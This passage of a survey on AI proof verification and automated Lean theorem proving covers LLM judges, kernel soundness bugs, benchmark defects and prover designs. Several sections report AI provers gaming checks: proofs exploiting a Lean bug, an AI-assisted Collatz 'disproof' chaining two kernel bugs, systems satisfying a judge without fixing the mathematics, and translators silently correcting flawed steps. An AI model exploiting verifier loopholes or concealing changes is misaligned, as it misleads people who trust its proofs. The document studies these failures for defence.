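These rates are close to those of a judge that Kong and colleagues trained on expert corrections. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. Compared with a single reading, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. If the readings had been independent, only about 19% of the valid proofs would have passed all eight. The judge evidently repeats most of its verdicts, including the mistaken ones, so eight readings provide much less information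 than eight independent ones would.

Longer reasoning can help more than repeated quick judgements. Pandit and colleagues raised the small model gpt-oss-20B's harmonic mean from 60% to 71% by letting it reason for longer, while a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference. A vote may work better if the judges have different biases. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) deliberately combines a model that gives too much credit with one that gives too little.

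Checking proofs step by step can also help. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 accepted some flawed research proofs and rejected some valid ones when asked directly for a verdict. An agent that examined each step, and had to confirm each suspected flaw before rejecting a proof, caught all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The result is encouraging, but 21 proofs are too few for a reliable estimate.

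When checking proofs, a model may miss the kinds of errors it makes when writing them. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so those errors may simply have been subtle.

A system that keeps revising a proof until its judge accepts it may learn to satisfy the judge without fixing the mathematics. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) checked for this by having human experts grade its system's olympiad proofs without seeing the automatic grades. The two sets of grades agreed closely, and the paper suggests treating a large difference as a warning sign.

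In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another check them for errors. The first copy revised each proof until the second accepted it. Le Duc and Liberti reported solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures, but they warned readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, because they were still translating the proofs into Lean and asking human experts to check them.

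## What does it establish that a proof assistant accepted a proof?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and the axioms the proof uses, provided the software has no relevant bug. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the formal statement. Someone still has to check whether that statement means the same as the theorem in a paper or the problem in a benchmark. Mismatches seem to be far more common than errors in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

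### From source text to kernel

Before Lean can check the proof that x²y + 2y + 1 = 0 has no integer solutions, a component called the elaborator has to turn the typed statement into a complete expression in Lean's core language. The typed `0` and `+` could refer to several kinds of zero and addition, and the elaborator fills in the integer versions because x and y are integers. The tactics then build the proof, and the kernel checks it against the elaborated statement. If the proof passes, Lean records the theorem, and later proofs can cite it. The kernel doesn't process the typed text or the paper that goes with it.

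The proof may also depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as clock arithmetic does with 1 and 13. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that isn't empty. Jiang and colleagues say that an accepted proof shows that one particular statement is derivable, relative to a stated logic, axioms and dependencies.

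Few mathematicians work in type theory, but this matters less than it might seem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that standard set theory can be expressed in the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and that a version of this type theory can be expressed in set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

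### Four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. The following month the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained on the Xena blog what readers should ask before they conclude that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which put the same questions to its own Lean files, gives all four:

1. Does the formal statement say what its author claims?
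2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Compiling a formal proof can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would make no claims about the code until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

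### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

The question about the statement is the hardest to automate. Buzzard illustrates it with a two-line definition, which looks essentially like this:

```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The sign `∀` means "for all", and `Prop` is Lean's type of statements. The definition resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement as written is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0, and a = 0 with b = c = 5 is also a counterexample. Requiring a and b to be positive repairs the statement, since any c that satisfied the equation would then be positive too.

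Lean compiles the faulty definition because the definition only names a statement. No proof of the statement would compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice the problem.

A proof assistant gives no warning when a formal statement is true but differs from the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, it is false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum, so it cannot be proved. Suppose instead that someone changes "there is an x such that for every y" to "for every y there is an x". The statement now says that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y proves this, and Lean will accept that proof as readily as a proof of the real theorem.

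### When the statement depends on thousands of lines

A Lean expert can spot an error in a two-line formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. But many research theorems involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define yet, so their formal statements come with their own definitions, which a reader also has to check.

The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the theorem, which is stated in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. Most of these lines don't affect the theorem's meaning, but around 5,600 contain the essential definitions, including those of all the sporadic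 groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

According to Buzzard, the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But if a faulty definition had put groups that aren't simple on the list, the theorem that every finite simple group is on it could still be true. Catching that error would also require a formal proof that everything on the list is a simple group.

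A formal statement without a proof lacks even this evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) whose code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that Lean had checked the proof of the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it had.

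### The theorem may be right and the written proof wrong

Even when the statements match, the formal proof may use a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between faithfully translating a written argument into Lean and using it as a guide to find any Lean proof of the theorem. A model doing the latter can repair or replace a bad step without reporting the change. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong.

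They report a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, where the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean code therefore doesn't verify the argument in the paper, though the mismatch is no objection to the formal theorem.

A faithful translation must resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that doing so is in general harder than Turing's halting problem. As with Hilbert's tenth problem, this result doesn't show how often a translator will fail on ordinary cases.

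### What axiom audits and Comparator add

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including through other theorems. The list exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, and it also includes any axioms that someone added. An unfamiliar axiom may be harmless, or it may assume as much as the theorem itself, so a person has to check it.

An axiom audit doesn't establish that the proved theorem is the one requested. A program called Comparator addresses this by having the person who sets the problem write the statement and its definitions in a challenge file, while the prover supplies a separate solution file. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, shows a settings file that names the theorems to check and permits only the three standard axioms.

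*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses Comparator to grade a new benchmark. When a model finishes, the grading system copies the model's Lean files into a fresh workspace with no network access. Comparator then checks that the statements of the results and the fixed definitions are unchanged, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that Lean accepts the proofs. A separate kernel, nanoda, checks the successful proofs again.

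These precautions are necessary because models have satisfied weaker graders without proving the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three such cases among DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean had reported success even though its kernel had not verified the theorems, a fault Lean's developers have since fixed.

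Comparator can't check whether the challenge file is correct. A trivial proof would pass if the file contained a trivial theorem, and no valid proof could pass if it contained the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human experts wrote the statements for AutoformBench, and other experts reviewed them.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

All of this assumes that the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. In July 2026 that assumption briefly turned out to be wrong. The Collatz conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete disproof of the conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI.

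Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement with no valid proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any other false theorem. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. For certain complicated definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary version, and some parts of the original could drop out of it before the kernel had checked their types. Ordinary Lean files couldn't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks those parts earlier. A program that passed a definition directly to the kernel could. The rules of Lean's logic were not at fault, since the kernel had simply failed to enforce one of them.

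Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura objects that an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

### What a second kernel adds

The false disproof also passed nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both bugs. An up-to-date version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

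Lean's developers fixed several other soundness bugs that summer. The table is based on Lean's release notes of July 22, July 28 and September 14.

| Release | Fault | What separate checks would have done |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A malicious program could interfere with a kernel running in the same process | Comparator was not affected |
| July 28 | The kernel left part of some definitions unchecked | Comparator was affected; nanoda did not share the bug |
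| September 14 | The kernel's answer about whether two expressions are equal could depend on earlier queries | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| September 14 | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not fully work out a type | Nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| September 14 | An overflowing counter could corrupt memory | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime were not affected |

OpenAI's internal models found the three September bugs. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources.

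Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was sceptical about independent checking in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He also thinks that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels and waste memory by storing complete proofs. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes were found by deliberate testing and not through false theorems in somebody's ordinary work.

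An accidental false proof is very unlikely to pass both kernels, because it would need to hit a bug in each. But a model searching for any way to get a proof accepted can combine unrelated bugs, as happened in the Collatz disproof, though each extra kernel makes this harder.

In October Lean began to ship with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so accepting it still requires some trust in that kernel. Bugs in the compiler or runtime could also affect con-leche. To reduce this risk, the developers produced a Rust version, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

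Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to the largest AI-generated developments, at least one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Errors in benchmark statements

Benchmarks of formal theorems have far more mundane defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five, including miniF2F, FormalMath and ProofNet, a collection of university-level exercises. One FormalMath problem asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 is also of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers, and that the converse is false. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0.

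| b | True value of b² − 4b + 5 | Lean's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

When a = 1, a² + 1 is 2, which is no longer a value of b² − 4b + 5. The formal statement is false, so no prover can solve the problem.

In another FormalMath problem, the error makes the theorem trivial. For every positive n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version also imposes the condition for n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can meet the condition, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes about such sequences.

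The original problem can also be wrong. An item in ProverBench gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula should have u + x√3 in place of x + u√3. Then n = 1 gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides of the equation are 16. The Lean version also leaves out the definition of u.

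Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such problems with programs that flag suspicious patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The programs raised 4,833 flags across 13 released versions of the five benchmarks. For 398 of these flags, Lean certified a real problem, for example by proving that the statement was false.

These counts are not error rates, because many flags are false alarms, one statement can trigger several, and some problems appear in more than one version. Half of the 398 certified issues concern the use of axioms in ProverBench. But the programs can't detect a statement that is well formed but doesn't mean what was intended, so the number of defects could be higher.

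Language models can help check formal statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Human auditors can also misjudge statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise in ProofNet for omitting the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. The result holds in every dimension given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's axioms, so the formal statement is true and more general than the original.

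### When translation removes an error

If a prose argument contains a mistake, a faithful translation into Lean should contain it too, so the proof should fail. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic translators preserve mistakes. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had GPT-5.2 make each one invalid. Eight systems then translated both versions, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or refute each resulting statement.

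In one example, a step starts from 3^x = 5 and correctly arrives at 45, and an altered version changes the 45 to 51. The translator Kimina made x a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the altered version's assumption was impossible, and its wrong conclusion became provable.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four models specially trained for translation did it often. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, also did it most often on the three harder problem sets, perhaps because its training had rewarded provable output. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. The true rates could be higher, because the method counts only failures that the prover can confirm. About 2% of the altered steps may still have been valid, according to other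 models, but that is too few to explain the results.

Silent correction is useful to someone who wants a Lean proof of a true theorem and doesn't need it to follow the source's argument. But when someone uses Lean to check a written proof, silent correction can cause a flawed step to be accepted.

### How defects change a score

False statements lower scores because they have no proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems with certified defects and gave them to two provers, which solved none. Once the problems were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. Weakened statements raise scores. The provers tested had lower pass rates on ProofNet#, in which people had repaired such statements, than on the original ProofNet.

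The two effects can cancel out. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 statements are false and another 10 are trivial. A prover that solves half of properly stated problems will solve 40 of the other 80 and all 10 trivial ones, for a score of 50%, the same as on a corrected version. But a prover that solves 20% of properly stated problems will score 26%, and one that solves 90% will score 82%. The defects shrink the gap between these two provers from 70 points to 56.

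Papers often omit the benchmark version, which makes comparisons even harder. The seven versions of miniF2F covered by the audit had between 0 and 13 certified issues each.

If the grader checked the proofs properly, Logical Intelligence's perfect score on PutnamBench shows that none of the formal statements in its run is false. Some of them could still be easier than the original problems.

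## How does a language model find a formal proof?

Language models find formal proofs mostly by trial and error. The model writes part or all of a proof, and Lean checks it and returns either the remaining goals or an error message. The system then decides what to try next. Systems differ mainly in how much the model writes before each check and in what they do after a failure.

### One proof, step by step

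The table shows one route to a proof that x²y + 2y + 1 = 0 has no integer solutions. The steps are schematic and written in words instead of Lean commands.

| Step | What the model proposes | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Show that no integers x and y satisfy the equation |
| 1 | Suppose that some x and y do, and call the equation h | From h, derive a contradiction |
| 2 | Claim that x² + 2 divides 1 | (a) From h, prove the claim; (b) from h and the claim, derive a contradiction |
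| 3 | For (a), offer −y as the other factor | (a) From h, show that 1 = (x² + 2)(−y); (b) as before |
| 4 | Rearrange h | (b) From h and the claim, derive a contradiction |
| 5 | Deduce that x² + 2 ≤ 1, since no divisor of 1 exceeds 1 | From h, the claim and this inequality, derive a contradiction |
| 6 | Use the fact that x² is never negative | None |

Before each step, the system gives the model a text listing the current goals and the facts available for proving them. The model writes a tactic and Lean runs it. Step 2 increases the number of goals because it introduces a useful fact, which must also be proved.

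A real search would also include failures. Right after step 1, the model might try to derive a contradiction with the tactic `linarith`. Lean would return an error, because `linarith` works with linear inequalities and h isn't linear. The goals would stay the same, so the model could try something else.

A valid step in the wrong direction can waste much more work. Suppose the model splits the problem into even x and odd x. The even case is finished almost immediately, because the left side of the equation is then odd and can't be zero. But some part of the odd case will stay open however finely the model divides it by remainders, because no argument from remainders can prove this theorem. The system has to backtrack to the state before the split. Lean's feedback doesn't show this, because every step was correct. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Scaling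 Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that Lean's feedback is local, and the consequences of a bad plan may appear only many steps later.

### Searching tactic by tactic

*LeanDojo-v2* (2026), a toolkit for building Lean provers, describes the possible proofs as a graph in which each node is a state of the goals and each edge is a tactic leading to another state. If a model suggests eight tactics in every state, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences of six tactics, so the system has to choose which states to explore.

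In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced GPT-f, which combined a language model with this kind of search. It wrote proofs in Metamath, a system where each proof step is very small and explicit. According to Jiang and colleagues, 23 of GPT-f's proofs were accepted into Metamath's main library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

Best-first search always continues from the state with the highest score. A simple score is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tactics that led to it. This penalizes long proofs. After six tactics with a probability of 50% each, the score is 1.6%, lower than that of a single tactic with a probability of 5%. Some systems therefore adjust the score for length, and others train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how promising a state is.

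HyperTree Proof Search, published in 2022, distinguished two kinds of branching. Only one of the tactics the model suggests for a goal needs to work, but if that tactic produces several new goals, the system has to prove them all. For example, the divisibility claim and the even-odd split are alternatives, but a proof that uses the split must deal with both cases. *Reap* (2026) describes the method as inspired by AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go.

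AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, developed this approach much further. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with three billion parameters that takes the current goals as input and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take. If there are several goals, the estimate is for the longest branch, and the search favours the goal that looks hardest. After the even-odd split, it would therefore tend to work on the odd case, which is harder.

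To choose between tactics, AlphaProof balances how good each one looks against how little the search has tried it. Leaving out some refinements, the score of a tactic is

Q + c·P·√N / (n + 1)

Here P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that state, and c controls how much the search explores. Q is γ^(k − 1), where k is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1. A tactic that would finish the proof has a Q of 1, and Q falls as the estimated number of remaining steps rises.

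Suppose that γ is 0.9 and c is 1, and that the network strongly prefers the even-odd split. These numbers are invented.

| Tactic | Steps left (k) | Q | P | Tries (n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: even-odd split | 3 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Early: divisibility claim | 6 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Later: even-odd split | 12 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Later: divisibility claim | 6 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.87 |

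The search first works on the split into cases. As attempts to prove the odd case fail, the estimated number of steps left rises from 3 to 12, and the search switches to the claim that leads to a proof.

### Writing the whole proof at once

Other models write a complete proof before Lean checks anything. The model can plan the argument as a whole, and each attempt needs only one check. But the model isn't shown the goals that remain after each step, so an early mistake can invalidate the rest of the proof.

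The simplest way to use more computation with this method is to sample more proofs. The number of proofs sampled is hard to compare with the budget of a tree search. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists 64 × 5,000 for HyperTree Proof Search and 25,600 for an early version of Goedel-Prover, but the first figure counts steps within searches and the second counts complete proofs.

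Independent attempts also waste information, because the model can't use the errors from one attempt in the next. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. They started with Claude Opus 4.5 writing single proofs for 100 Putnam problems and added one feature at a time. The largest improvement came from showing the model its last attempt and Lean's errors so that it could revise the proof, and the second largest came from a longer memory. When the model kept short notes for itself, it proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower cost, than when it was given a record of its last five attempts. A tool for searching Mathlib helped less. Sampling more independent proofs mainly helped with the easier theorems.

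### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Suppose a proof needs four lemmas and the model has a 20% chance of proving each one, independently of the others. It will prove all four in a single attempt with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so it will need 625 attempts on average. If it can work on the lemmas separately and keep each proof it finds, it will need an average of five attempts per lemma, or 20 in total. But a person or a program has to find the right lemmas first.

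*Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a method from 2022, used a language model for this. The model turned a draft in ordinary prose into an Isabelle sketch with gaps, and Sledgehammer tried to fill the gaps with conventional automatic provers. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training pipeline, language models do both jobs. The large general model DeepSeek-V3 writes the sketch, and a much smaller prover with seven billion parameters works on the gaps. For the running example, a sketch could look like this:

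```
  rintro ⟨x, y, h⟩
  have hd : x ^ 2 + 2 ∣ 1 := by sorry
  have hle : x ^ 2 + 2 ≤ 1 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `sorry` marks a separate problem. Lean can check that the pieces fit together before anyone has proved them.

Sometimes a lemma is still too hard. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, deal with this by splitting lemmas into smaller lemmas:

1. A specialized prover makes four attempts at the theorem.
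2. If they all fail, a general model searches Mathlib, writes a proof in prose and turns it into a Lean sketch.
3. The prover makes four attempts at each lemma in the sketch.
4. If a lemma remains unproved, the general model judges whether it is true. If the lemma seems false, the system revises the sketch. Otherwise the general model tries to write a short proof itself.
5. Any lemma that is still unproved goes through the same process, up to five levels deep.

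The check in step 4 is necessary because a lemma can lose an assumption when the system separates it from the theorem. For example, the equation h implies that x² + 2 divides 1. Without h, the lemma would be that x² + 2 divides 1 for every integer x, which is false, since x = 0 would mean that 2 divides 1.

The prover solved about 75% of miniF2F in four attempts without splitting, while Hilbert solved 98% with two levels of splitting. However, the deeper versions also used far more computation, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting.

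Seed-Prover 1.5 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds proofs one lemma at a time. The model can check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib and run Python programs, and it can use these tools up to 28 times in a single attempt. The system stores each lemma that Lean accepts, so the model never has to write it again. On hard problems, another model first writes a proof sketch, and the prover tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma in it. If it disproves one, the system revises the sketch.

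### Finding the right theorem in Mathlib

Step 5 of the trace relies on the Mathlib theorem `Int.le_of_dvd`. A model that writes a slightly different name will get an error even if its mathematics is right. Requena and colleagues found that the most common errors came from confusing or misusing Mathlib's theorems and tactics.

ReProver, from 2023, looks up relevant theorems for the model during the search for a proof. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes more recent tools, some of which accept a description in ordinary language and others of which use the current goals as the query.

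Retrieval can save computation even when it hardly changes the score. With retrieval, Hilbert's result on miniF2F rose from 97.9% to 99.2%, while the average number of calls to the general model on problems that needed splitting fell from 862 to 548. The need for retrieval varies by subject. Seed-Prover 1.5 made about ten searches per attempt on graduate-level algebra problems and one or two on Putnam problems.

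### General coding agents

A general coding agent can treat a Lean proof like any other program that has to compile. Numina-Lean-Agent uses Claude Code, a tool made for software development, and needs no additional training. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes its work on the 2025 Putnam competition, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the Lean code and could consult other models, including a prover based on Gemini 3 Pro that worked in prose. For the hardest of the 12 problems, the developers switched to a setup that started from a hint by GPT-5.2 and used a coordinator to assign planning, sketching and proving to separate agents.

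Ganguly and colleagues' EasyProver can launch copies of itself to try another strategy or prove a helper lemma. Each copy starts with an empty memory and returns its findings, so its failed attempts don't fill the parent's memory. This resembles tree search, but the parent model reads the results and chooses what to pursue, while AlphaProof uses a formula. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 copies. Aleph Prover, which solved all of PutnamBench, also directs its own work. According to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), it plans subproblems, checks them in Lean and updates the plan.

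### Learning from checked proofs

Proofs written by people are a natural starting point for training. AlphaProof learned from about 300,000 examples of a tactic applied to a set of goals, all taken from Mathlib. That is little data for a language model, but Lean's checks make it possible to generate more.

In expert iteration, the model attempts many problems it hasn't solved. Lean checks the attempts, and the developers add the successful proofs to the training data and train the model again. The improved model can then solve some harder problems, and the cycle repeats.

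Reinforcement learning uses the result of Lean's proof check as a reward. In each round of training, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A correct proof scored 1 and an incorrect proof scored 0, and the training favoured proofs that scored higher than others for the same problem. If all 32 proofs fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

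When success is rare, all of the model's attempts at a theorem often fail, and it learns nothing from them. If the model proves a theorem in 0.16% of attempts, as in the last example, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9984³², or about 5%. In a round with 256 such theorems, the model would learn from only about 13. If the problems were the separate lemmas, each with a 20% chance of success per attempt, at least one attempt would succeed for 99.9% of them. For this reason, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training problems at the expert-iteration stage included lemmas from sketches.

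Problems that are too easy don't help either, because 32 successful attempts at a problem are as uninformative as 32 failed ones. Chen and colleagues removed the problems that their model could prove repeatedly in trial runs and those it couldn't prove at all. During training, the model's success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

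AlphaProof's developers needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. They used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with multiple versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. Such errors matter much less in training than in a benchmark, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement and learn from success at either.

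For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the target theorem, many of them easier, and AlphaProof trained on these while continuing to attempt the original. For x²y + 2y + 1 = 0, useful variants might assume that x is even, or replace 2y with 3y. This took two to three days for each of the three problems AlphaProof solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

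The model is also rewarded when a proof is accepted only because of a loophole. This may be why DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced proofs that relied on a bug in Lean.

### Specialized provers or a general model in a simple loop?

In 2025 there was a strong case for using specialized provers. Varambally and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 49% of miniF2F problems with 16,384 attempts per problem, while the much smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 75% with four attempts. General-purpose models could often find an argument but struggled to write it in Lean.

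General models have since become much better at writing Lean, and in October 2026 Moalla and colleagues asked whether elaborate systems were still worthwhile. Their program, h1, gives a general model a Lean file to edit. Lean checks the file after every edit, and the model can search Mathlib or test a fragment at any time. If the finished proof fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or reaches its spending limit.

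The most informative comparisons use the same model in both systems. Goedel-Architect plans a set of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, its best result on PutnamBench was 597 of 672 problems, using four runs per problem and starting from proofs in prose. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in one run, at an estimated $1.08 per problem, compared with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect.

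The comparison with Numina-Lean-Agent is less direct. On the 12 Putnam problems from 2025, h1 solved seven with Opus 4.5, and Numina solved four without its prose prover. The full Numina system, with help from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, solved all 12. The extra components helped Opus 4.5, but h1 also solved all 12 without them when it used only GPT-5.2, a stronger model.

A general model can also beat a trained prover. DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 solved 43 of the 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X, compared with a published score of 34 for the specialized Leanstral 1.5. This comparison doesn't control for the underlying model or the amount of computation.

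More elaborate systems sometimes did better than the simple loop. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system that combines language models with AlphaProof, solved one open problem on which Lean ran out of time in all 16 of h1's attempts. MerLean, another elaborate system, solved one more problem than h1 on a test of doctoral-level theorems when both used Claude Opus 4.7.

These results don't show that planning or lemmas are useless, because a model in h1 can still use both. Moalla and colleagues object only to prescribing them in advance. The results also don't show that training on formal proofs is unnecessary, because the companies behind the strongest general models disclose little about their training, which may well include a great deal of Lean.

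### What does a score measure?

Each row of this table shows how changing one part of a system affected its results on problems from PutnamBench. A TPU is a Google chip for running AI models.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General model: gpt-oss-120b to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hilbert's procedure and specialized prover | 88 to 462 of 660 |
| Loop and tools: Requena and colleagues' agent to h1 | Gemini 3 Flash, with a limit of $20 per problem | 18 to 69 of 100 |
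| Search time per problem: 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours | AlphaProof's trained network | 28% to 39% |

All three changes had a large effect, so a score measures the whole system, including its budget. Some of the effect has little to do with mathematics. In Requena and colleagues' agent, the model rewrites the whole file on each attempt, and 42% of the failed checks stopped at a line that tried to load a nonexistent library file. This error can't happen in h1, because the file already loads all of Mathlib.

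Reporting pass@1 doesn't show how much computation a system used, because a single attempt can be almost any size. One attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its plan, and one by Requena and colleagues' agent allows 50 rounds of revision. h1's longest successful attempt took 95 hours. Moalla and colleagues recommend reporting how many problems a system solves at each level of spending, including the cost of failures.

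The ranking of two models can depend on the system they run in. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Flash in Requena and colleagues' agent, but Gemini 3 Flash did better in h1, where both had the same budget.

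## How far have systems got on benchmarks of formal theorems?

By the end of October 2026, automated systems had proved every statement in miniF2F and PutnamBench, two collections of competition problems, and all 100 graduate-level problems in the private half of FormalProofBench. Harder tests remain, particularly in doctoral-level algebra.

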